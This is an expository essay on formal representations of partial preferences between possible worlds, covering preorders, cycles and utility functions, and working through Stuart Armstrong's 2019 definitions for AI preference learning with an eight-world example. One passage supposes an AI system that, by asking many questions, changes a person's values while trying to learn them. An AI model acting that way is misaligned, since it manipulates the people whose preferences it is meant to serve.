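# Representing partial human preferences between possible worlds

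## What an incomplete comparison of worlds is

A partial preference between possible worlds ranks some pairs of worlds and leaves the rest unranked. In logic and decision theory, a possible world is a complete description of how things are or might go. Someone who says "I would rather live near my friends than far from them" has ranked every pair of worlds that differ only in the distance to friends, but has not said whether being in debt near friends is better than being solvent far away. Much of what people say about their preferences is partial in this way, and several fields have developed mathematical ways to represent it.

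Philosophers came first. Sören Halldén in 1957 and Georg Henrik von Wright in 1963 proposed the first complete systems of preference logic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). Computer scientists took the subject up for software that recommends products or supports medical decisions, where users seldom have the patience to give a full ranking, as Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004), in *CP-nets*, point out. The phrase "partial preference" comes, in the present sense, from Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI alignment. (The encyclopedia uses the same words for something else: a preference in one respect only, such as liking one design for a building because it is cheaper.)

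### Worlds, features and pairs

Comparing worlds on paper requires a way to name them, usually a list of features. Boutilier and colleagues treat each outcome of a decision as an assignment of one value to every feature. Armstrong begins *Partial preferences and models* (2019) in much the same way, with real numbers as the values. Logicians use elementary sentences as the features. In the models that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) describes, each sentence of this kind is true or false at each world, and a preference relation holds between the worlds themselves.

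A description of this kind is complete only relative to its list of features. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* acknowledges that nobody can deliberate about anything close to the size of a fully determinate world, and mentions a proposal to use smaller alternatives that cover the aspects under consideration. The list is therefore a modelling choice, and a comparison that seems correct based on three features may no longer hold when a fourth is relevant.

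Even a short list of features produces many worlds. With n yes/no features, there are 2^n worlds and 2^n(2^n − 1)/2 pairs. Three features give 8 worlds and 28 pairs, which anyone could compare in a few minutes. Ten give 1,024 worlds and 523,776 pairs, which would take six days at one answer a second without stopping. Twenty give over a million worlds and about 550 billion pairs, which would take some 17,000 years at the same rate. If the person has a complete and orderly ranking, a sorting procedure can skip most of the pairs, but it would still need around 20 million answers for twenty features, and gaps in the ranking make skipping harder. Boutilier and colleagues call direct assessment "usually infeasible" for this reason. The solution is to let one statement cover many pairs.

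Which pairs of worlds a stated preference covers depends on how one reads it. The encyclopedia's example is a preference for having a dog over having a cat. This may mean that having a dog and no cat is better than having a cat and no dog. If the speaker already owns a cat, it may mean that having both is better than having just the cat. Sven Ove Hansson makes the reading explicit with a function f that takes two sentences, p and q, to a set f(p, q) of pairs of worlds, called the domain of the comparison. The preference for p over q then holds when A is at least as good as B for every pair (A, B) in the domain. If the speaker means "all else being equal" (*ceteris paribus*, which has its own logic), the domain contains only pairs that match on every feature the comparison is not about.

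### Eight worlds and two statements

A small example makes it possible to compare schemes by number. It has three yes/no features: N, basic needs met; S, strong social connection; and G, a good safety net. A triple NSG names a world, so 101 is the world with needs met, little connection and a good net. Somebody makes two statements:

- When needs are met, more connection is better.
- When they are not, a better safety net is better.

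If we read both statements with all else equal, the one about connection ranks 111 over 101 and 110 over 100, and the one about the safety net ranks 011 over 010 and 001 over 000. These rankings cover 4 of the 28 pairs of worlds.

| Kind of pair | Pairs | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Needs met in both worlds | 6 | 2 |
| Needs unmet in both worlds | 6 | 2 |
| Needs met in one world only | 16 | 0 |
| All | 28 | 4 |

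The two statements leave all sixteen mixed pairs open, so they don't rank 111, where everything is well, above 000, where nothing is. They don't even rank 111 above 100. Most people would think 111 better, but it has both a better safety net and more connection, so the two worlds are not equal in everything else, and the speaker has not said what a net is worth once needs are met. Boutilier and colleagues note a related weakness that remains even when a person has a settled preference on every feature. Someone who prefers a1 to a2 and b1 to b2, all else equal, ranks a1b1 highest and a2b2 lowest, but has not ranked a1b2 against a2b1, because that requires more information about how they would trade one feature for the other.

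A third statement, "needs met is better than unmet", would let us compare worlds in one group with worlds in the other. It appears later in the example.

### Preorders, cycles and completions

The basic relation in nearly all of this work is "at least as good as", written ≽. The other relations come from it:

- A is strictly better than B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not.
- The person is indifferent between A and B, written A ~ B, when both hold.
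- A and B are incomparable when neither holds.

A preorder is a relation ≽ that is reflexive (every world is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C). It may leave any number of pairs unranked. A preorder with no unranked pairs is complete, and is an ordinary ranking from best to worst with ties allowed.

By transitivity, if a chain of stated comparisons leads from A down to C, then A dominates C even if nobody compared the two directly. In the example, no world occurs in more than one of the four ranked pairs, so there are no chains and the number of ranked pairs stays at four.

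Chains of preferences can also run in a circle, or cycle. The encyclopedia retells George Schumm's case of three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. The buyer prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green one and box 3 to box 1 for its blue one, and in each comparison she finds the other two colours equally attractive. Each judgement looks reasonable, so any scheme that builds comparisons of worlds out of comparisons of features risks producing cycles. The standard objection to cycles is the money pump. A stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay ten cents for each swap, so a dealer can keep trading with her until her money runs out. The argument assumes that some sum is always small enough for her to pay, which some philosophers reject. A simpler objection, when the aim is to record preferences, is that no ranking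 can agree with a set of statements that together imply some world is better than itself.

A set of strict comparisons over finitely many worlds has a completion, meaning a ranking of all the worlds that agrees with every stated comparison, if it contains no cycle. We can build one by repeatedly choosing a world that no remaining world beats, ranking it next and removing it. This fails only if every remaining world is beaten by another remaining world, which in a finite set implies a cycle. If some comparisons are weak ("at least as good as"), the condition to check is Suzumura consistency, which van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024) describe in *Small amendment arguments*. It requires that if a chain of weak comparisons runs from A down to B, with each world at least as good as the next, then B is not strictly better than A.

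An incomplete comparison usually has many completions. Eight worlds have 40,320 rankings without ties. Each of the four comparisons in the example halves that number, leaving 2,520. World 111 is second from the bottom in some of these rankings, and world 000 is second from the top in others.

### Telling a gap from a tie

If a person shrugs at the choice between two worlds, they may think the worlds are equally good or be unable to rank them. Slightly improving one of the options can help distinguish these cases. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), give the example of a week in Iceland and a week in Seoul, neither of which seems the better holiday. A better meal on the flight to Reykjavik would improve the Iceland trip. If the two holidays had been exactly equal, the improved trip would also have to be better than Seoul. But most people who hesitated before would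 still hesitate, so the holidays were not equal.

Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and Joseph Raz made its pattern the mark of incommensurability in 1986. It works only if the change is small. One cannot run it within the eight-world example because yes/no features have no small steps, and going from 110 to 111 adds a whole safety net. One would have to add a minor feature, such as a slightly shorter walk to the library, and see whether it settles the preference between 110 and 101.

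The step from "equal" to "the improved one must win" relies on transitivity. Van Hees and colleagues show that the argument is valid for a given triple of options if and only if, within that triple, A ≻ B and B ~ C together imply A ≻ C. Someone who drops this principle can accept all the judgements about the holidays and still have a complete relation without cycles, in which the improved trip beats the original and both tie with Seoul. Such a pattern is plausible. The encyclopedia's example is a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, where no one can taste the difference between neighbours but anyone can taste it between the ends. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* runs the argument in reverse, starting from completeness. On that view, the test can support incomparability only if one has an independent reason to keep transitivity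 rather than completeness.

This seems right about what the argument proves on its own. It matters less for the schemes discussed here, because a scheme that records preferences as a preorder assumes transitivity, and within a preorder the test does separate gaps from ties. The test does not settle the nature of the gap. Raz takes such options to be incomparable. Ruth Chang holds that they stand in a fourth relation, parity, and John Broome thinks it is vague which of the ordinary relations holds. A preorder can represent all three cases only as a missing entry.

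### What a single utility function does to a gap

A utility function assigns a number to each world, with higher numbers for better worlds. If there are finitely many worlds, every complete preorder has a utility function, which can be built by numbering the ranks from the bottom up. An incomplete preorder has no utility function in the full sense, where A ≻ B holds exactly when u(A) > u(B) and A ~ B holds exactly when u(A) = u(B). Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so such a function would rank every pair of worlds, including the pairs that the preorder leaves unranked.

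Giving unranked worlds the same number would contradict the speaker's ranking of the eight worlds. *Why Not Subagents?*, an essay on agents with incomplete preferences, considers this approach for pizza toppings, where someone with no preference between mushroom and anchovy would have to assign them equal utility. In the speaker's ranking, 110 and 101 are unranked, so u(110) = u(101). Worlds 101 and 100 are also unranked, so u(101) = u(100). Then u(110) = u(100), but the speaker said that 110 is better than 100.

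One can ask for less, and require only that u(A) > u(B) whenever A ≻ B. Such a function always exists when there is a completion, but it contains comparisons that nobody made. Take the most literal function for the example: a world's utility is the value of S when needs are met and the value of G when they are not. It respects all four stated comparisons. It also ranks 12 further pairs and declares the remaining 12 tied. Among the new rankings is 001 over 101, which differ only in whether needs are met, and the function has them the wrong way round by almost anyone's lights. Anyone who sees only the numbers can't tell this ranking from one that the speaker asserted. (Taking all the admissible functions together avoids the problem, at a cost in bookkeeping.)

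Another way to keep a single utility function is to add a threshold, so that A counts as better than B only if u(A) exceeds u(B) by more than some margin. If the margin is fixed, the encyclopedia treats differences within it as indifference, so the relation is still complete. If the margin can vary from pair to pair, this method can represent any strict relation without cycles over a finite set. But it then needs a number for every pair, which loses the compactness that made utility functions attractive, and it still doesn't distinguish incomparable worlds from equally good ones.

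### Three sources of a gap

People leave pairs of worlds unranked for different reasons. Sometimes no one has asked them to compare the two. This is probably why 101 and 001 are unranked in the example, since most people would answer at once. Sometimes they have considered the question but not made up their minds, as might happen with 110 and 101, where they have to weigh connection against a safety net. Others have thought it through and believe the two worlds cannot be ranked. The encyclopedia's suggested example is the destruction of the pyramids at Giza compared with the extinction of the giant panda.

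Gray's *Optimization and Maximization* explains Amartya Sen's distinction between "tentative" incompleteness, where the person has not yet settled a comparison, and "assertive" incompleteness, where the person denies that the comparison is possible. The encyclopedia instead classifies gaps by how many ways they could be filled. There may be exactly one way, because there was already an answer to find; several, because the outcome depends on how the person decides; or none. The two classifications don't match exactly, since an undecided person may turn out to have had a view all along or may be free to go either way.

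What to do about a gap depends on its cause. If an answer is missing, one should ask for it, and if the person is undecided, one should give them time. Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2020), in *On the aversion to incomplete preferences*, observe that keeping options open has value for someone who expects to resolve the comparison before the final choice. If the person expects no resolution, an extra option may only be a burden, and in their model adding it can make a menu worse. Filling such a lasting gap with a number overrides a view the person actually holds. A preorder represents all these cases as the same missing entry, so distinguishing them requires an additional record, such as a list of the questions to which the person replied "neither".

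Five questions bring out the differences between the schemes that people have proposed:

1. Which pairs of worlds may a statement rank? Under the strict reading of "all else equal" it was 4 of 28.
2. How does a comparison depend on conditions, such as whether needs are met?
3. Can the statements contradict one another, so that some chain makes a world better than itself?
4. How much computation does it take to find such a contradiction, or to decide whether one world dominates another?
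5. What can't a person express in the scheme at all? Candidates so far are trade-offs between features and the difference between "equal" and "can't say".

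## Armstrong's three definitions of a partial preference

Stuart Armstrong defined partial preferences in March 2019 and revised the definition in July and again in September. All three versions describe a comparison that someone makes inside a mental model that includes only a few features of the world. He wanted to build a single utility function from such comparisons, which explains some of his choices, but the definitions can also be used on their own to record incomplete comparisons. They differ mainly in which pairs of worlds one statement can rank. Armstrong's notation changes between essays, so W denotes the set of all worlds throughout.

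### March: foreground and background

The March definition, in *Partial preferences and models*, splits the description of a world in two. The foreground features are the ones the comparison is about, and their values form a set Y. Everything else is background, with values in a set Z. An "addition map" combines a foreground value y and a background value z into a world, which we can write as (y, z). A partial preference consists of two foreground values, y+ and y−, and this judgement:

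(y+, z) is better than (y−, z), for every z in Z.

Armstrong's example is his own choice between walking and running home. The foreground might include how tired he is, how running would feel and how people would look at him, or only the monster with teeth behind him. Sweden's GDP, the distance to the Voyager 2 space probe and the number of malaria deaths are all background. If he prefers to run, each world in which he runs ranks above the world with the same background in which he walks. The domain of the comparison, in Hansson's sense, has one pair of worlds for each element of Z.

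How much a statement covers therefore depends on which backgrounds Armstrong includes in Z. Sweden's GDP is irrelevant to the trip home only while it stays in a "reasonable range". If it had suddenly dropped to zero, or if malaria had killed 99.999% of the population, he would no longer choose his pace in the same way. Z contains only the backgrounds within the range, so the statement doesn't cover the others.

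One reader of *Partial preferences and models* asked how this differs from a causal diagram in which the foreground features directly cause the decision. Armstrong replied that an extreme background could reverse the decision, for instance if someone were filming it and various moral and immoral groups had bet billions on the outcome. He agreed that the two look much alike when the background stays within the standard range.

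Restricting Z can also express an ordinary condition. In the eight-world example, one statement was that more connection is better when needs are met. Its foreground is S, and Z contains the two backgrounds in which N = 1, one with a good safety net and one without. The statement then correctly ranks two pairs of worlds. But the notation uses Z both for limits the speaker chose, such as "when needs are met", and for limits the speaker never considered, such as the exclusion of Sweden when someone talks about walking home.

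Armstrong grants that people's idea of Z is "implicit, incomplete, and often wrong". He thinks this is harmless, because it makes no difference to the trip home whether he believes malaria kills thousands or millions. That seems right for mistakes inside the range, but mistakes about where the range ends are more serious. Two people can agree on every word of a statement and still disagree about which worlds it covers, and the definition includes no method for finding the boundary.

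### Worlds on a twisted strip

The March definition also has a technical condition. Armstrong pictured Y and Z as smooth spaces and the addition map as a "local homeomorphism". Roughly, this means that small changes to y and z together can move the world in every direction, and that each small movement of the world comes from exactly one small change to the pair. A reader, Holmes, found a case where this condition rules out an obviously reasonable preference.

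Suppose that the worlds form two separate Möbius bands, each a strip whose ends are joined after a half twist, and that every world on one band is better than every world on the other. Let the background be the position around the loop, so that Z is a circle. If y+ is the middle line of the better band and y− is the middle line of the worse one, then (y+, z) is better than (y−, z) at every position z, which is all that the judgement in the definition requires.

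The condition on the map requires changes in y to move the world sideways, off the middle line, so Y must contain more than these two values. For that to work all the way round, a narrow strip along the middle line would have to look like an ordinary paper ring, on which left stays left. But going once round a Möbius band swaps left and right. So no addition map satisfies the condition, and "the better band is better" does not count as a partial preference.

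Holmes also showed that the problem cannot arise if Z is contractible, meaning one can shrink it to a point without tearing it. This is true of an ordinary range of GDP figures but not of a circle. He conceded that his example was artificial but was not satisfied with that answer, since approaches to AI safety should be robust against flaws in our understanding of physics. Armstrong replied that he had already replaced the definition because of other problems.

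The objection is sound, but it only affects the smoothness condition, which the comparison doesn't need. Without that condition, the two bands cause no difficulty. With finitely many worlds, the condition is empty anyway because there are no small movements, so it doesn't affect either statement in the eight-world example.

### July: any preorder

Armstrong gave up the March definition because a single March preference can't express "the more people smile, the better the world is". Let w(n, v) be the world in which n people smile and everything else is as in v. The smile preference ranks w(3, v) over w(2, v), w(2, v) over w(1, v), and so on down. A March preference has only two foreground values, so one that ranks three smiles over two can't also rank two over one. In his July 2019 essay *Toy model piece #1*, Armstrong calls this a major flaw.

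How much this matters depends on the goal. If at most ten people can smile, ten March statements, one for each step, can represent the whole preference, because the rest of the ranking follows by transitivity. But Armstrong wants one mental model to produce one partial preference, and nobody thinks about each of the ten steps separately.

The March formula can express the whole chain in one statement if z is also a number of smiles. Let y+ be 1 and y− be 0, and let the addition map add the two numbers. Then z + 1 smiles are preferred to z smiles for every z. This works because different pairs (y, z) now name the same world: one plus two smiles is the same as zero plus three. But the number of smiles is now part of the background, so the split between what the comparison is about and what it holds fixed no longer means anything. Armstrong took each pair to be a different world, and on that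 reading the formula can't express the chain.

The July definition drops the split and defines a partial preference as any preorder on the worlds. In the smiles example, w(m, v) ≽ w(n, v′) holds exactly when v = v′ and m ≥ n. Any March preference becomes a preorder if we add that each world is at least as good as itself.

This generality lets in cycles. Armstrong's example is someone who thinks that Australia's cities get nicer as you go clockwise along the coast, from Sydney to Melbourne, Adelaide, Perth, Darwin, Brisbane and back to Sydney. In a preorder, transitivity then makes each city at least as good as every other, so all six are tied. A reader asked what happens if a person says w1 < w2 < w3 < w1. Armstrong answered that no preorder contains such a pattern, and that the best one can get is w1 ≤ w2 ≤ w3 ≤ w1. The preorder thus loses the person's claim that every step is an improvement,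 and is the same as that of someone who likes all the cities equally.

Preorders can also take many forms, with 29 possible on three worlds and 642,779,354 on eight. Armstrong expected most of them never to come up. In what he called the "sensible" case, the worlds fall into separate chains, with no comparisons between chains. The smiles example has one such chain for each v. A reader pointed out that w1 < w3 and w2 < w3 together make a preorder that does not fall into chains, and Armstrong agreed that preorders in general need not do so.

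The reader still objected to the word "sensible", arguing that if every sensible preference looks like the one about smiles, a person can express a view only about the feature that n stands for, never about anything in v. The reader also raised the gap between mixed pairs in the eight-world example, which is a version of the reader's own illustration. Armstrong replied that one would add a third preference, for having needs met over extreme poverty, since no single partial preference is supposed to contain everything a person cares about.

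That reply is fair, but it means we have to judge the scheme by how sets of preferences work together. Armstrong's own complaint about the July definition was instead that turning a preorder into a utility function took a complicated procedure, because preorders can have so many shapes. He had also told Holmes that preorders were a less intuitive picture of how people think, and that he might look for something more general than the March definition but less general than a preorder.

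### September: a one-to-one map

He presented it in *Toy model piece #4* in September 2019. W is now a finite set of worlds, each with its whole history. A partial preference consists of a subset X of W and a one-to-one map l from X into W, with this judgement:

x is better than l(x), for every x in X.

One-to-one means that l never maps two different worlds to the same world. We can think of l as an edit that makes a world worse. For "I prefer a chocolate ice-cream to getting kicked in the groin", X contains the worlds with the ice-cream, and l replaces the ice-cream with the kick. For "n + 1 people is better than n people", l removes one person.

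We can see what shapes such a preference can have by drawing an arrow from each x in X to l(x). At most one arrow leaves any world, because l is a function, and at most one arrives, because l is one-to-one. Since W is finite, following the arrows from any world leads either to a world outside X, where the path stops, or back to a world already visited. That world must be the starting point, because every other world on the path already has an arrow coming in. So the arrows form separate chains and closed loops.

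In the ice-cream case, every chain has two worlds. In the population case, each chain runs from some maximum number of people down to zero. Eight worlds can form separate chains without loops in 394,353 ways, counting an unranked world as a chain of one. That is about one in 1,600 of the preorders that the July definition allows.

If no world in X is the result of an edit, every chain has exactly two worlds and the definition reduces to the March definition, with X containing the worlds (y+, z) and l replacing y+ by y−. Both statements in the eight-world example are of this type.

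| Statement | Foreground | Allowed backgrounds | Map l |
|---|---|---|---|
| When needs are met, more connection is better | S | N = 1, any G | 111 → 101, 110 → 100 |
| When they are not, a better safety net is better | G | N = 0, any S | 011 → 010, 001 → 000 |

The two maps have no world in common, so we could merge them into one map with four arrows. By the formula, this would count as a single partial preference, even though it combines two unrelated thoughts. The formula also doesn't require a world to resemble its edited version. A map may take a world with ice-cream and peace to a world with a kick and a war. Armstrong interprets l as "the key difference in features" between the two worlds, but this is advice about how to choose l. The March definition had a separate symbol for what stays the same. The September definition has no such symbol, and "all else being equal" appears only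 in the instructions for using the formula.

Armstrong dropped the background because, for some preferences, no single split into foreground and background works for all worlds. Suppose population is the foreground and the background is an idyllic village, a human population confined to Earth or a civilisation that spans the stars and includes many human uploads (people whose minds run on computers). The village might hold thousands of people and Earth trillions. A population of 10^20 is possible in the star-spanning civilisation but makes no sense in the village. The worlds therefore can't be exactly the combinations in Y×Z, which would pair every population with every background and give all the chains the same length. Near any particular world the split still works, since removing one person changes the population and leaves the rest alone, and the map requires only a local edit.

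The map can also contain a closed loop. For example, a map that takes each Australian city to the one before it along the coast represents every city as better than its predecessor, all the way round. This definition preserves the contradiction, whereas the July preorder erased it. Armstrong removes it later by giving all the worlds in a loop the same utility. A loop in a single map is easy to find by following the arrows.

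Another reader suggested defining these preferences directly as preorders made of separate chains and cycles, which would save a layer of abstraction. Armstrong agreed that the two approaches were equivalent, but he found maps more intuitive and closer to what people seem to have in their minds. The approaches are equivalent for chains, because a finite ranking without ties determines which world comes immediately below each one. They are not equivalent for loops, because the opposite maps "nicer as you go clockwise" and "nicer as you go anticlockwise" give the same preorder, a six-way tie.

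Armstrong had written in *Toy model piece #1* that the best way to model the partial preferences in people's minds was an empirical question. His case for the maps rests on intuition, so the question was still open in September.

### How many maps a set of comparisons needs

A reader working through Armstrong's ideas asked about "I prefer apples to both bananas and peaches", which doesn't rank bananas against peaches. The map would have to take a world with an apple to both a world with a banana and a world with a peach, but a map has only one value for each world. The July definition handles this case. Armstrong replied under *Toy model piece #4* that he would split the statement into two preferences, one for each of the other fruits. The reader then wondered whether the mistake had been to treat any simple sentence about preferences as one partial preference.

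Armstrong doesn't give a general formula for how many maps a finite list of direct comparisons must be broken into, but we can derive one. Each world has two counts, the number of comparisons in which it is the better side and the number in which it is the worse side. The minimum number of maps needed to cover the list is the largest of these counts across all worlds.

At least k maps are needed. If a world is the better side of k comparisons, each map can contain only one of them, because a map has a single value at that world. The same is true if the world is the worse side of k comparisons, because each map is one-to-one.

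The claim that k maps are always enough restates Dénes König's edge-colouring theorem. We can draw each world twice, in a left column for its role as the better side of a comparison and in a right column for its role as the worse side. Each comparison is then a line from left to right. The theorem guarantees that we can colour these lines with k colours so that no two lines of the same colour share an endpoint, which means the lines of each colour form a one-to-one map.

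Colour the lines one at a time, and suppose that the next line joins a on the left to b on the right. Each of these points has at most k − 1 coloured lines so far, so each has at least one unused colour. If some colour is unused at both, use it for the new line. Otherwise some colour, say red, is unused at a but used at b, and another, say blue, is unused at b but used at a. Start at b and follow its red line to the left column, then a blue line back to the right, then a red line again, for as long as possible. This path reaches the left column only along red lines, so it never reaches a, which has none. Now swap red and blue along the whole path. Lines of the same colour still don't meet, and red is now unused at both a and b, so the new line can be red.

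For the apples, k is 2. The two statements in the eight-world example have k = 1, so they fit into one map. If the speaker adds that met needs are better than unmet needs, all else equal, then 111 is better than both 101 and 011, and k rises to 2.

The number of maps we need depends on which comparisons we list. With zero to ten smiles and a fixed background, the ten comparisons between neighbouring numbers need one map. If we also list the comparisons that follow by transitivity, there are 55 in total, and the world with ten smiles is the better world in ten of them, so we need ten maps. It makes sense to remove any comparison that the others imply before counting maps.

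The September definition needs only one map for the smiling example if worlds are described by how many people smile, but it needs more if the description includes who smiles. Suppose there are ten people, and any one person's smile makes the world better, all else equal. The world in which nobody smiles is then the worse side of ten comparisons, one for each person who might start to smile. None of the ten follows from the others, so we need ten maps, such as "it is better if Anna smiles". Each of these maps has only chains of two worlds and is therefore a March preference. So when worlds are described in this detail, the preference that led Armstrong to abandon the March definition takes as many statements under the September definition as under the March one.

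Comparing one world with many others also takes many maps. In *Toy model piece #1*, one of the thoughts that Armstrong treats as a single mental model is that being embarrassed on stage is worse. If this means "worse than any other way to spend the evening", and the speaker has fifty other evenings in mind with no ranking among them, then the September definition needs fifty maps to represent that one thought. A single preorder could represent it. The September definition therefore avoids the wilder preorders, but it also excludes some comparisons that people make in a single step.

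Splitting statements into maps also makes contradictions harder to notice. If one map takes apples to bananas, another takes bananas to peaches, and a third takes peaches to apples, no single map contains a loop, but the three together do. Finding such loops requires searching the arrows of all the maps at once, which takes time roughly proportional to the number of worlds and arrows. That is fine for eight worlds, but with twenty yes/no features, a single unconditional statement about one feature already has 524,288 arrows.

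### Which comparisons count as input

Even with a definition of partial preferences, we still need a way to identify which ones a person has. People aren't thinking about most of their preferences at any given moment, but a question can bring them to mind. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong proposes to include the judgements that such a question would produce. He uses "hypothetical" to mean a short event, such as a friend's question, an email or something on television, that makes the person picture a situation and judge it. The person has to think about the situation but doesn't have to answer.

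He represents the judgement by a function J. Its inputs are two sets of states in the person's mental model, for example "my friend believes a lie" and "my friend knows the truth". The sign of J indicates which set the person prefers, and its size indicates how strongly. Swapping the inputs reverses the sign. Each set of states corresponds to many worlds, so J alone does not determine which worlds are preferred to which others. The three definitions determine this by pairing worlds with the same background or by specifying a map.

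Armstrong requires the questions to be short, and each must be the first that the person gets within some period, such as a week. He wants something close to the person's initial reaction, because an AI system that could ask long series of questions might change the person's values while trying to learn them. The questions may still be about something new, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if someone discovered a living tribe of them. The "one step" takes the person slightly beyond what they have already considered, but the question doesn't ask what they would think if they were wiser or better informed.

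No one could put all these questions to a real person, since each is meant to be the first one asked. Armstrong accepts this and treats the full set of answers as an ideal that an AI system would have to estimate. He also expects the answers to contradict one another, depending on wording and timing. When a reader asked whether the questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to choose, he replied that they do a bit of both.

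Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines asking someone how much they would pay for a small violin. The answers vary widely, with a mean of about 5.5. Some of the variation depends on whether the person is asked in the morning, at midday or in the evening, and on whether the question describes the violin, accurately, as "handmade". One could take the mean, give more weight to the evening answers because there are fewer of them, or ask whether the person really cares about handmade things. Armstrong thinks that in practice one could ask only one or two questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed and further answers became tainted. A reader wondered whether he had this backwards, since people's opinions usually improve when they think about a subject for longer.

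The reader has a point if the aim is to find out what someone would endorse on reflection. If the aim is to record what they think now, the first reaction is the more natural choice. Either way, the representation has to handle conflicting answers. If someone prefers an apple to an orange today and the orange tomorrow, the two answers give opposite arrows between the same two worlds, which is the shortest possible contradiction. Armstrong sees such reversals as conditional preferences. Adding the date or the time of day to the list of features makes the two answers apply to different worlds. That works for the morning and evening prices of the violin, but it is less convincing for a change of wording, unless the wording of the question also counts as a feature of the world.

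Armstrong also distinguishes simple preferences from composite ones. His example of a composite preference is about the 2019 Notre-Dame fire. Ten firefighters could go in and save a relic said to be part of the True Cross, with a 10% chance that all of them die. Armstrong considers several points before answering. The relic is certainly not part of the True Cross, but it is an important medieval object that millions of people would value. A 10% chance of ten deaths is about as bad as one certain death. Firefighters accept such risks as part of their job, though they are probably young and have many years to lose. People would still enjoy the cathedral without the relic. He concludes that saving the relic isn't worth the risk, but says he would change his mind if the risk were lower.

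He counts this conclusion as a collection of partial preferences connected by a process of reasoning, rather than as a partial preference itself. The reasoning also involves preferences about what to consider and what to ignore. A simple preference comes from one model and one comparison. For example, someone might immediately feel that no object of merely sentimental value is worth a human life, or that something millions have worshipped is well worth ten lives.

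*Full toy model for preference learning* describes a robot that sorts objects, including red cubes, from a conveyor belt into bins. The robot has a simple preference for a red cube in the correct bin over one on the floor, and another for a red cube on the floor over one on the belt. It combines these two preferences to compare a cube in the correct bin with one on the belt.

*Toy model piece #5* explains why such a derived answer should not count as separate input. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, those preferences already place A above C. Recording that comparison separately does no harm in a preorder, but when preferences have strengths, as Armstrong's do, the same information could count twice and push A and C too far apart. The extra comparison would also raise the number of maps from one to two. The distinction between simple and composite preferences thus gives a reason to remove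 implied comparisons from the list.

The distinction is harder to apply than to state. One person may say "They should stay out" after a long deliberation like Armstrong's, while another who never weighs objects against lives may say it immediately. Both rank the same pair of worlds in the same way. Since Armstrong defines a partial preference by what happens in the person's mental model, a list of answers isn't enough without knowing how each person reached theirs.

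## Turning partial preferences into one utility function

In his Research Agenda v0.9 (2019), Armstrong starts with one person's partial preferences at one moment and aims to combine them into a single utility function over worlds. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) classifies the plan as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine does most of the inference about what a person wants.

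Armstrong wants to turn human preferences into a utility function for two practical reasons, not because he thinks they already form one. An AI system that can rewrite itself may also rewrite its goals, and he thinks utility functions survive this much better than preferences with gaps and cycles do. He expects human preferences to become fixed in the near future anyway, and would rather write down something stable now than let an unstable set drift until it settles by chance. Utility functions are also easier to move from one agent or situation to another than other kinds of goal are.

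He calls this "synthesising" the function rather than learning it because he doesn't believe a finished one exists in a person's head. Many constructions are therefore possible, and he hopes the choice between them won't matter much as long as the result avoids disasters. One reader of the agenda agreed that some formal synthesis is needed but doubted that it should produce a utility function.

### Centring each chain on zero

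Armstrong's July definition allowed any preorder, but he expected most partial preferences to sort worlds into separate chains. For a chain of n + 1 worlds, numbered from k = 0 for the worst to k = n for the best, *Toy model piece #1* gives world k the utility 2k − n. Neighbouring worlds are two units apart, and the chain averages zero. A chain of three gets −2, 0 and 2, a chain of four gets −3, −1, 1 and 3, and a world that the preference doesn't cover gets 0. Armstrong wanted to rank the worlds in a chain without making them, as a group, better or worse than the worlds outside it.

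For preorders with other shapes, he used an optimisation. It merges the worlds in any cycle into one point and links each world to those immediately below it. It then minimises the sum of the squared utility differences across the links, while respecting the order, keeping the average utility at zero and fixing the total of the differences at twice the number of links.

Suppose that a > b > c > d and also a > e > d. There are five links, so the utility differences across them must total 10. Both routes lead from a to d, so each has length 5. The longer route has three steps of 5/3 and the shorter one has two steps of 5/2. This puts e between b and c, although nobody had compared e with either.

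A reader tested the rule on two chains, A < B < C < D and X < Y < Z. World D gets 3 and Z gets 2, so D ranks higher. The reader then added two copies of X, each differing by the position of a single atom, with an extremely weak preference X″ < X′ < X. The five worlds in the second chain now get −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, so Z ranks above D, although neither world has changed. Avoiding this would require describing worlds in about the same detail everywhere.

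Armstrong replied that all the steps within one partial preference are supposed to be equally strong. The faint preference among the copies is a separate partial preference with a tiny weight. It gives the copies −2, 0 and 2 times that weight, and D stays above Z.

The reader also suggested keeping everything in one preference and dividing each squared difference by the strength of the step. Armstrong liked this formula, which does make the steps proportional to their strengths. But if the rest of the procedure stays the same, it makes the reversal worse. The chain has four links, so its length is still 8. The two faint steps shrink to almost nothing, the other two grow to almost 4 each, and Z rises to about 5.6. If the total length also depends on the strengths, Z gets about 2.8, which is below D again. But with five versions of X instead of three, Z gets about 3.1, because the average that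 the rule sets to zero still counts every copy.

The reader who gave the eight-world example pointed out that worlds in a preference about good worlds get the same average utility as worlds in a preference about bad worlds. In the example, each of the two statements makes two chains of two worlds, so every world gets 1 or −1. Worlds 111, 110, 011 and 001 get 1, and the other four get −1. The average is zero both for worlds with needs met and for worlds with needs unmet. The "most literal" utility function gave the same ranking, with both 011 and 001 above 101.

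Armstrong replied by adding the third preference, for having needs met. If we do this by the July rule, with all else equal and the same weight, the four worlds with needs met gain 1 and the other four lose 1. Worlds 101 and 001 then both score 0, even though the speaker has just said that 101 is better. The sum respects the third preference everywhere only if that preference has a weight above 1. So adding the preference is a reasonable reply, but summing the functions is a poor way to carry it out.

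### Giving every chain the same length

If each step between neighbouring worlds had a length of two, a chain that runs up to a trillion people would have a length of two trillion, and the preference for more people would outweigh almost anything else in a sum. In *Toy model piece #4*, Armstrong instead gives each chain a total length of 1, so two worlds that are n steps apart in a chain of m worlds differ by n/(m − 1).

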